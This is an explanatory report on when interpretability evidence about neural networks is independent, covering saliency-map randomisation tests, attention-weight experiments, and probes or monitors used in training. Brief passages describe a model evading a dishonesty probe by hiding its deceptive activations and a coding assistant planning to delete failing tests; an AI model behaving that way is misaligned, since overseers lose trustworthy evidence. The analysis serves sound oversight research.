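# Independent evidence about AI models when the explanation method is part of the model or its training

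## What makes evidence about a model independent

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training. An engineer who looks through the weights learns almost nothing about why the network rejected a loan application or found a tumour in a scan, so researchers have built tools that explain what a network does. Some score each part of an input by how much it affected the output. Others analyse the numbers inside the network, or the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Developers and auditors use the results as evidence, for instance that a model is honest, or that a diagnosis is based on the lung rather than the hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray.

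How strongly an explanation counts as evidence about a model depends on how the explanation was produced. Often it describes a finished network that never used it. But some networks compute their output from the explanation, and some training procedures reward a network for what the explanation shows. The evidence is then partly a product of the network being examined, so the explanation can be reassuring for reasons unrelated to whether the reassurance is true.

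### The network and the tools that explain it

The forward pass is the computation that turns a network's input into its output, such as a photograph into a probability of 0.93 for "husky". The training loop is the process in which a program repeatedly scores a network's outputs or internals and changes its weights to improve the score. In each cycle, a program training a spam filter might feed it a labelled email, measure the error and shift the weights slightly to reduce it.

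An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For a chest X-ray, the scores can be shown as a heat map over the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a network and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. The simplest version uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. There are no known correct scores to check the results against. One common requirement is that the scores add up to the prediction, but if two features together produce an output of 0.9, then scores of 0.9 and 0 meet it, and so do 0.45 and 0.45. As Wang and colleagues point out, one prediction cannot determine *d* unknown scores, so researchers add conditions to narrow the choice,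 and even these may not yield a useful explanation.

Attention weights are numbers that sum to one and determine how much information a network takes from each position of its input. For example, a translation model processing the word "it" might put a weight of 0.7 on "dog" and spread the remaining 0.3 over the rest of the sentence.

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from them. For example, researchers might record a language model's activations on true and false statements, then fit a probe to tell the two apart from the activations alone. A monitor is any system that reads a model's outputs, activations or chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes before its answer) and flags unwanted behaviour. One example is a second language model that flags a coding assistant's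 reasoning when it contains a plan to delete failing tests. In this report, a "detector" is any probe or monitor that returns pass or fail.

### Likelihood ratios and sources of error

A reading is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For evidence E and hypothesis H it is

P(E given H) / P(E given not H),

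and multiplying the odds of H before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose a probe stays silent on 96 per cent of a model's honest answers and on 12 per cent of its dishonest ones. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of honesty. If the probe stays silent on 96 per cent of both, the ratio is 1 and silence is worth nothing, although the figure for honest answers has not moved. Most of the trouble with explanations comes from the bottom half of the fraction, which is also the half that people forget to measure.

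Independence concerns where errors come from. In Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, two philosophers of science separate a pair of ideas that often go under this one name. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, as when two microscopes work by unrelated physics. They are probabilistically independent if, once it is settled whether H is true, learning one result does not help to predict the other:

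P(E1 and E2 given H) = P(E1 given H) × P(E2 given H),

with the same equation for "not H". The condition matters whenever anyone combines several detectors, because only then can the likelihood ratios simply be multiplied together.

Independence is meant to rule out agreement that comes from an error-prone feature the methods share. Stegenga and Menon give the example of the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had discovered inside bacteria. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and biochemists went on to purify it and study its function. But the original observations all relied on the same technique for preparing samples, and most scientists now think the mesosome is an artefact. A shared assumption is a problem only if it has a real chance of being wrong. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, for example, but their agreement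 still counts because nobody seriously doubts wave optics.

How a source goes wrong also matters. An unreliable instrument can be modeled as a device that returns random answers. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) instead treats it as systematically biased. This restores the old rule that varied evidence confirms better than uniform evidence, although more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. Systematic bias usually describes the errors in explanations of neural networks better than randomness does, because a probe that misreads one kind of deception will keep misreading it however many times it is run.

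Unlike a microscope, an explanation of a model can also fail to be independent because the process being tested can itself produce errors in the explanation.

### A thermometer that controls a heater

A thermometer that hangs on a wall, unconnected to anything, gives fair evidence about the room. If it is wired to a heater that switches on whenever the reading falls below 20°C, then an hour later the reading is close to 20 whether the windows are shut or one is open, because the heater runs more when a window is open. The reading is also close to 20 if the sensor has drifted and the room is cold.

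*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), which deals with an electric current in a device that makes hydrogen, writes the measured value as *y* + *f* + *ω*, where *y* is the true value, *f* is a sensor fault and *ω* is random noise. The controller can only act on the measured value, so the measured value settles at the set point and the true value settles at the set point minus *f*. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads two degrees too high, the display shows 20 while the room stays at 18. The display would also show 20 with a sound sensor, so as evidence that the room is warm enough, the reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

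Engineers who maintain large buildings face this problem too. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) describes how a controller drives a biased sensor's reading back towards its set point, so a monitor that checks only that sensor finds nothing unusual. The fault appears elsewhere, in valves that are open further than they should be and in other sensors that no longer agree with the biased one. Chahine and Noura therefore predict each temperature from the readings around it and look for a mismatch with the sensor's own reading.

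Two details of the thermostat example also apply to neural networks. First, a bad reading is still informative. If the display shows 14, something is wrong, perhaps with the heater. Second, the thermostat may still be a good way to heat a house. Connecting the sensor to the heater makes it less useful as a check but lets it control the temperature, which is often sensible as long as someone keeps a second thermometer that isn't connected to the heater.

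### Where the explanation sits

An explanation can sit outside the model, inside the forward pass or inside the training loop.

An explanation method is outside the model when researchers apply it to a finished network and don't feed the results back into the model or its training. Examples are a heat map drawn after the diagnosis and a probe that no training run has ever used. Such methods are called "post-hoc", and Wang and colleagues contrast them with "ante-hoc" ones, in which the model itself is transparent enough to follow, as a small decision tree is. The weakness of post-hoc methods is that the network may not be explicable in the chosen terms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this to ordinary training, which optimises for prediction and does not create explanatory variables that the prediction depends on. On this view, post-hoc methods can succeed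 but are not guaranteed to. Even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because many different models may fit the same data equally well, each with its own explanation.

That is an argument for moving the explanation inside the forward pass, so that the network has to compute its output from it. Attention weights are already part of the forward pass. Some models go further by selecting a few words of a document and classifying it from those words alone. A chain of thought is also part of the computation, since each later word depends on the text before it. These designs can make the network more transparent, but the explanation may then be less independent of it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanation of its own answer comes from the same process as the answer and has no special access to that process. If the model misreads the question, the misreading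 can affect both the answer and the explanation. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision being explained.

An explanation method becomes part of training when its output affects the model's weights. Developers might penalise a network whenever a probe flags dishonesty, reward it when its heat maps match outlines that doctors have drawn, or include a monitor's verdict on its chain of thought in its score. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire recommends something of this general kind. McGrath compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback, in which developers train first and evaluate afterwards, and proposes adding feedback by using explanations to steer what the network learns from each example.

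An explanation method can be post-hoc, part of the forward pass, part of the training loop, or more than one of these. A gradient map is post-hoc by construction, but it also becomes part of the training loop when someone adds it to the training objective. A chain of thought that a monitor grades during training is part of both the forward pass and the training loop.

### Three ways to lose independence

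A component inside the forward pass affects the output by construction, but this does not prove that the component means what its label suggests. In the simplest form of attention, the network multiplies the activations at each position by an attention weight and adds the results. Editing the weights will change this sum, except in special cases, and may change the answer. If the answer changes, the experiment has confirmed that the component is connected to the output, which the network's design already implied. It has not shown that a weight of 0.7 on "awful" means that the word "awful" produced the negative verdict, because earlier steps may have mixed information from the whole sentence into the activations at that position. The edit could change the answer just as readily whether the verdict came from that word or from the rest of the sentence, so it does little to decide between them.

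Optimisation weakens evidence in a different way, by making a good reading common among bad models as well as good ones. Under the penalty for dishonesty described earlier, the weights can shift so that the model gives fewer dishonest answers, or so that its dishonest answers produce activations that the probe does not flag. Either change reduces the penalty by the same amount. To the extent that training produces the second change, the 12 per cent in the earlier example rises and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. How far the ratio falls is an empirical question, and it depends on which change is easier to reach from where the network starts.

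Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this principle in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei wants the tools that look inside models to work like a test set, the data that developers hold back from training to measure how well it worked. Training directly on the tools' output would destroy their independence. Repeatedly adjusting a training run in response to that output would feed the same information into training more slowly. McGrath agrees that using the tools in training conflicts with using them as a test, and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. McGrath also concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so both sets could make the same errors, as in the mesosome case.

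Evidence can also lack independence when researchers evaluate an explanation with the data, labels or metric that shaped it, even if nobody trained the network on the explanation. Suppose researchers instruct a model to lie in half of their examples, label those examples "dishonest" and fit a probe. The probe may have learned to detect lying or just the presence of an instruction to lie, and its accuracy on fresh examples from the same collection will be high in either case. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, warns that validating an explanation only on the distribution that produced it creates an illusion of understanding. It recommends tests that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcut, which here would mean testing the probe on lies that nobody asked for. New data alone also doesn't make a reused metric independent. If developers train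 heat maps to match doctors' outlines, a close match on new patients shows that the training worked, but not that the diagnosis depends on the outlined region.

The explanation can still be true despite any of these failures. Stegenga and Menon recount how Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of evidence in 1944 to argue that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics fairly objected that all six relied on a single purification step, which might have left traces of protein behind, but the hypothesis was correct.

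### Why a faithful explanation can be useless as a check

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation appears to a human reader, and requires a faithful rationale to have a causal link to the output. A faithful explanation is not necessarily good evidence that the model is sound, because it may not be independent. Independence concerns how the explanation's errors relate to the process under test, so an explanation can have either property without the other.

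When a thermostat's sensor has drifted, its reading still explains exactly why the heater switched off, because the controller used that number and changing it would have changed what the heater did. But the reading can't be used to check the temperature of the room.

A lending model could have the same structure. Suppose it scores each applicant on five named factors, one of them "stability of income", and adds up the scores to reach a decision. If training has turned "stability of income" into a stand-in for the applicant's neighbourhood, the five scores are still a causally exact explanation of the decision, but an auditor who reads them sees nothing wrong. A simpler and better test would be to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address and compare the decisions. This test explains almost nothing, since it does not show how the model works internally, but its errors do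 not come from the training that corrupted the score.

Faithfulness is also hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next. If a developer trains a network to score well on one of these proxies, a high score on it afterwards should be treated with suspicion, because the network was trained to produce that score.

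## Randomisation tests of attribution maps

An attribution map may have almost nothing to do with the network it is supposed to explain, which is a cruder failure than any described so far. An edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that such outlines look strikingly like the maps from several popular attribution methods. As a simple check, they proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and drawing the map again to see whether it changes.

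Some widely used attribution methods failed the randomisation test. Other researchers have since explained these failures mathematically and found flaws in the test itself, so a pass or a fail is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

### How to compute a map

An image classifier returns a score for every class it covers. A map explains one of these scores, S, for one input x.

The gradient map gives each pixel *i* the value ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the score S changes as that pixel changes. For the linear function f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2, the map is (w1, w2) for every input, so any change in the weights changes the map by the same amount. With weights of 3 and −1 and an input of (2, 5), the output is 1 and the map is (3, −1).

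Gradients can mislead when a score has levelled off. Once the score for "bird" has reached its ceiling, a small change to the beak may leave it where it is, even though the beak did most to raise it. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input b, usually a black image, to the real one:

(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα.

The values add up to S(x) − S(b). In the linear example with a baseline of zero, they are (w1x1, w2x2) = (6, −5), which add up to 1. A simpler method, gradient × input, gives the same values here. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are.

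Guided backpropagation changes the way the gradient travels back through the network. Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let y be a unit's input during the forward pass, R the gradient arriving at the unit from above and T the gradient it sends down. Writing 1[...] for a number that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, the two rules are

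gradient: T = 1[y > 0] × R

guided backpropagation: T = 1[y > 0] × 1[R > 0] × R.

The extra condition discards negative signals, which gives a much cleaner picture. The two maps are the same for a linear function, because it has no ReLU units, but they differ for f(x) = max(0, x1) − max(0, x2). At the input (1, 1), the gradient map is (1, −1) and the guided map is (1, 0). If randomisation changes the two output weights from 1 and −1 to 0.3 and −2, the gradient map becomes (0.3, −2). The guided map becomes (0.3, 0), which looks the same as before after rescaling for display.

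Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which slides small filters across its input and outputs grids of activations, A¹, A² and so on. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid A^k to get a weight α_k, and the map is ReLU(Σ α_k A^k). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Neither method applies to the linear example, which has no convolutional layer.

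### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues draw a map for a trained network, randomise some or all of its weights, redraw the map for the same image and measure how similar the two maps are. They do this with every weight randomised, and also in a cascade that starts with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and works down until every layer is random. In a separate run they randomise one layer and leave the others as trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

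In the label test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and train a second network of the same design until it matches the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training set. It can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. They compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

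The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, randomising its weights in 17 blocks. They also ran it on a small convolutional network and a small fully connected network, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They measured similarity with Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and computed it both with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the direction of edges in each region. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

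Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps showed no change on any of the networks, however many layers were randomised. The appendix includes a medical example, a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

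With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird in the photograph stayed visible after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether these maps pass the test therefore depends on whether the measure keeps the signs. After label shuffling, they still showed the digit clearly, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. The guided backpropagation maps did change visibly in this test, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

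Other researchers have used both tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), for example, applies them to networks that locate objects in a scene.

### Why some maps barely depend on the weights

Integrated gradients fails the weight test on photographs because it multiplies by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed that factor and repeated the test on an Inception network. The maps then looked random from about the third layer of the cascade, and their SSIM was almost half that of the full version. They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Both versions of the method were sensitive to BERT's weights, with a median similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers,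 and the method adds up the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores cancel and little of the input's own pattern remains. A method that fails the test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

Guided backpropagation needs a longer explanation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out for a network with random weights. Take one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by ReLU units and random output weights. A filter w applied to an image patch y activates its unit only if w·y is positive. Each active unit adds its filter to the map, multiplied by its output weight v. Averaged over many filters, the map at that patch is roughly

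E[h(v)] × E[w × 1[w·y > 0]],

where h(v) is v for the gradient and max(0, v) for guided backpropagation. The second factor points in the direction of y, because only filters that roughly resemble the patch are active and their other components cancel out. The first factor decides what happens to it. Random output weights average zero, so for the gradient the product vanishes and only noise is left. With the negative weights removed, the average is positive, namely c/√(2π) for normally distributed weights with standard deviation c. The guided map then reproduces the patch, and it does so for every class.

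Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. Only about a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Fully connected layers do not have this property, and one with 70,000 units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

Training only partly changes the result. Trained filters respond to some patches and not to others, so the guided map shows the image minus whatever the convolutional layers have filtered out. Nie and colleagues randomised the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16, an image network, and saw almost no change in the map. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map changed very little.

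Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and several related methods fail for a different reason. They start with the class score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. Some versions pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of the same vector.

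A toy case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose there are two pixels and each layer's matrix has the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After one layer, the first pixel receives 60 per cent of the relevance if it all started at the first unit, and 30 per cent if it all started at the second. After four layers, those shares are 43.3 and 42.5 per cent. The top layers therefore can do little more than rescale the map, even though they decide the class.

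Sixt and colleagues compared one network's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. The maps, scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.000371. Of the eight methods they analysed, only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, its maps converged too.

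Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain both groups with one theory that needs weaker assumptions about the random weights than Nie and colleagues' did. They interpret the maps more favourably, as pictures of the input information that the network uses in its decision rather than as scores for each pixel. A guided map could then be useful for seeing what the early layers discard, but it would still be a poor way to learn why the network chose one breed of dog over another.

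### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images had biased the results. An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. A random network may well produce a map that highlights the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. Similarity between the two maps is then not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the middle, could have the same problem.

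They therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, which made up half the set, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. The fine-tuned network was about 77 per cent accurate on these pairs. Both the gradient and the guided backpropagation methods passed this test, since their maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas with random weights the maps covered both pictures.

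The evidence consists of example maps that the reader judges by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against, although here the designers at least knew the right answer. The result also fits the theory better than it may seem to, because guided backpropagation does depend on the convolutional layers, and the new tasks teach those layers something that a random network lacks. Nie and colleagues found that its maps depend too little on the top layers, which cannot be tested by comparing a trained network with a wholly random one.

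Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between the weight test and a blurring test. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell, over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. The blurring test is imperfect too, because blurred images are somewhat unnatural, but Binder and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the weight test's ranking.

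The first is noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance near zero, so they get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. A gradient map may therefore look very different after randomisation partly because it was noisy to begin with.

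The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain important. By the theorem of Binder and colleagues, if one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute as much as the stronger is at most about 6 per cent. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network, a ResNet-34, left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

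Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input to reduce noise. This narrowed the largest gap between methods from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise accounts for about a tenth of the gap at most in these experiments. The other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

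(disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before,

with disorder measured as the entropy of the map's values. This version ranks guided backpropagation above the gradient.

The repaired tests are not good enough for ranking methods either. In some settings, Grad-CAM scored slightly below a map of random values. Hedström and colleagues also scored how consistently each version of the test behaves when they disturb the inputs or the network. All three versions, including the original, scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Every attribution method they tried changed at least slightly under randomisation, so every method passes if the test is treated as a simple yes or no.

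### What a pass or a fail establishes

A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as an attribution map. Changing one weight would change the map completely, so the program would easily pass the weight randomisation test, but the map would contain no information about why the network chose a class. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights in some way, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but far from sufficient.

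A fail is stronger evidence than a pass if the randomisation changed the network's output and a correct map for the new network would have to look different from the old one. Suppose that 95 per cent of faithful methods and 60 per cent of unfaithful ones would pass a well-designed test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is faithful by only about 1.6, while a fail divides them by 8. These percentages are invented, but any test that noise can pass will have a similar imbalance.

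Even a clear failure shows only that a map did not depend on certain weights for a certain task, which makes the map useless for questions whose answers depend on those weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, similarly treats sanity-check failures in general as cases where someone has used a method for a question it was not designed to answer. Its example is still guided backpropagation, whose failure it traces to the modified backward rule.

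Binder and colleagues conclude that the score should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map, and never as a way to choose between two methods that both pass. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses null tests in much the same way for reading individual neurons. It sets out nine checks to run before anyone interprets a model's neurons with a given set of prompts. Two are null tests, which check that a reading differs from what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce by itself. If either fails, nobody should read the neurons at all. The other seven have no pass mark and only establish the limits within which the reading holds. Each new model or set of prompts needs a new round of checks.

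### When the prediction is the sum of the map

In the methods so far, the map is not part of the network, so whether it depends on the weights is an open question. The design of the Hindered Transformer (HiT), an image classifier, settles that question. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built HiT so that each class score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each image patch. The map is these contributions arranged by patch position.

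An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. At every layer, attention mixes information between the patches, so by the end a patch's numbers reflect the whole image. An extra list, the classification token, gathers information from the patches, and a linear classifier turns it into class scores. HiT removes most of these connections. The patches no longer exchange information through attention, and the classification token does nothing except add up what attention takes from them. Leaving out some constants, which the network spreads evenly over the patches, the contribution of patch p to the score for class c is

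m_p = u_c · Σ s_p z_p,

where z_p is the content of the patch, s_p the attention weight on it and u_c the classifier's weights for the class. The sum runs over the layers and over the parallel attention units within each layer. This transparency costs accuracy: the larger HiT gets 75.0 per cent of ImageNet images right, against 83.6 per cent for a comparable ordinary transformer.

Jeanneret and colleagues ran the weight test on HiT, randomising layers from the classifier downwards. The correlation between the new map and the original fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They take this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

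HiT was very likely to pass the randomisation test, though not certain to. Its contributions add up to the score, so whenever randomisation changes the score, at least one contribution has to change too. This does not guarantee a pass, because correlation is unaffected when every contribution is scaled by the same positive factor. If four contributions go from (4, 2, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the score drops from 8 to 4, but the correlation between the two sets is still 1. Something similar could happen across a whole image if the patches' contents all pointed in nearly the same direction and differed mainly in how much attention they received. A random classifier would then multiply every contribution by about the same number, and the pattern would survive. The contents presumably differ a good deal more than that in a network that has to tell a thousand classes apart.

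The bigger difficulty is that neither a pass nor a fail would have shown much about the map. If the pattern had survived randomisation, the map would still have been an exact account of how the randomised network reached its score, because the sum holds for any weights. That fail would have revealed a property of the architecture, not a fault in the map. A pass confirms that the map and the prediction share their weights, which is already clear from the formula. The insertion test is better evidence. Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blank image, restored the patches in the order the map ranked them, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The average area under the curve was 0.57 for HiT's own map and 0.49 for Grad-CAM applied to the same network.

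It is still uncertain why a given patch is bright. Its attention weight s_p depends on the whole image, because the weights must sum to one across the patches and the classification token has already gathered information from all of them in earlier layers. A patch of water next to a gull could make a large contribution because of something in the water, or because the gull's wing raised the patch's attention weight. The map looks the same in both cases, and randomising the whole network would not distinguish them, because it would scramble the map either way.

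To tell them apart, a researcher would have to randomise only the query and key projections, which set the attention weights. HiT suits this experiment well because its patches receive nothing from the classification token, so their contents z_p would stay the same and only s_p would change. If the map kept its shape and the network still classified correctly, the bright patches would be bright because of what they contain. If the map changed a lot, it had depended mostly on attention, and a bright patch would be weak evidence that the network had relied on that patch's contents. A trustworthy map should therefore stay the same in this test, whereas in the original test it should change.

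## Experiments on attention weights

In the Hindered Transformer, a patch may be bright because of its own content or because the rest of the image raised its attention weight. Language researchers ran into the same ambiguity years earlier. Attention weights were the first widely used explanation taken from inside the forward pass. A network that classifies film reviews computes them anyway to make its prediction, and a heat map of the weights over the words looks like a list of reasons for that prediction. In 2019, several groups began changing the attention weights in trained networks to see whether the predictions changed too.

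### A two-word example

An attention layer computes a raw score r_i for each word and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,

a_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j),

which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Each word also has a value vector v_i, a list of numbers that represents it at this point in the network. The layer adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights,

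o = Σ_i a_i v_i,

and in the simplest designs the rest of the network receives only o.

Suppose a review consists of the words "awful film", with weights of 0.9 on "awful" and 0.1 on "film". The value vectors are nearly equal, (2.0, 1.0) for "awful" and (1.9, 1.1) for "film", so the weighted sum o is (1.99, 1.01). A final step multiplies these two numbers by −1 and −0.5, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive, here 0.076. Swapping the weights, so that "film" gets 0.9, changes o to (1.91, 1.09) and the probability to 0.079. The heat map now highlights "film" instead of "awful", but the prediction has barely changed.

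In general, moving weight ε from word i to word j changes o by ε(v_j − v_i), so shifting weight affects o only to the extent that the value vectors differ. If the vector for "film" were (−1.9, −1.1), the same swap would change the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

The two vectors can be this similar because most of the networks in this debate mix information between words before the attention layer. They often do this with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and keeps a running summary. The vector for "film" may then already contain the information that the film was awful.

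### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM networks with attention. Some classified film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug reactions or hospital discharge summaries. Others answered questions about a text or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

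"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. The paper measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two measures put roughly 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Across all tasks and classes, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores.

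On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a gold standard, and long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, but that noise should also have reduced the agreement between the two measures. The encoder seems to be the main reason attention agreed less. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

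They then shuffled the attention weights among the words of each input 100 times, leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For many inputs the change was small, even when one word had held most of the weight. For example, the network gave a film review containing the phrase "a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006.

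In the last experiment, Jain and Wallace deliberately searched for misleading weights. For each input, an optimiser looked for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output within 0.01 of the original output (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. For many inputs, the distance was close to the maximum. For the review above, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace point out that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word chiefly responsible for the output.

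In one exception, changing the weights did change the output when a network had predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, and that the network no longer predicts it without them.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the important vectors among those that reach the attention layer, rather than the important words in the original text. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one again, and ran the last part of the network to see whether it still chose the same class. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes.

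Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, as one would hope. But in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. These figures come from networks whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, so a single removal could take away a large part of the text. The decision often stayed the same partly because the text repeated information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

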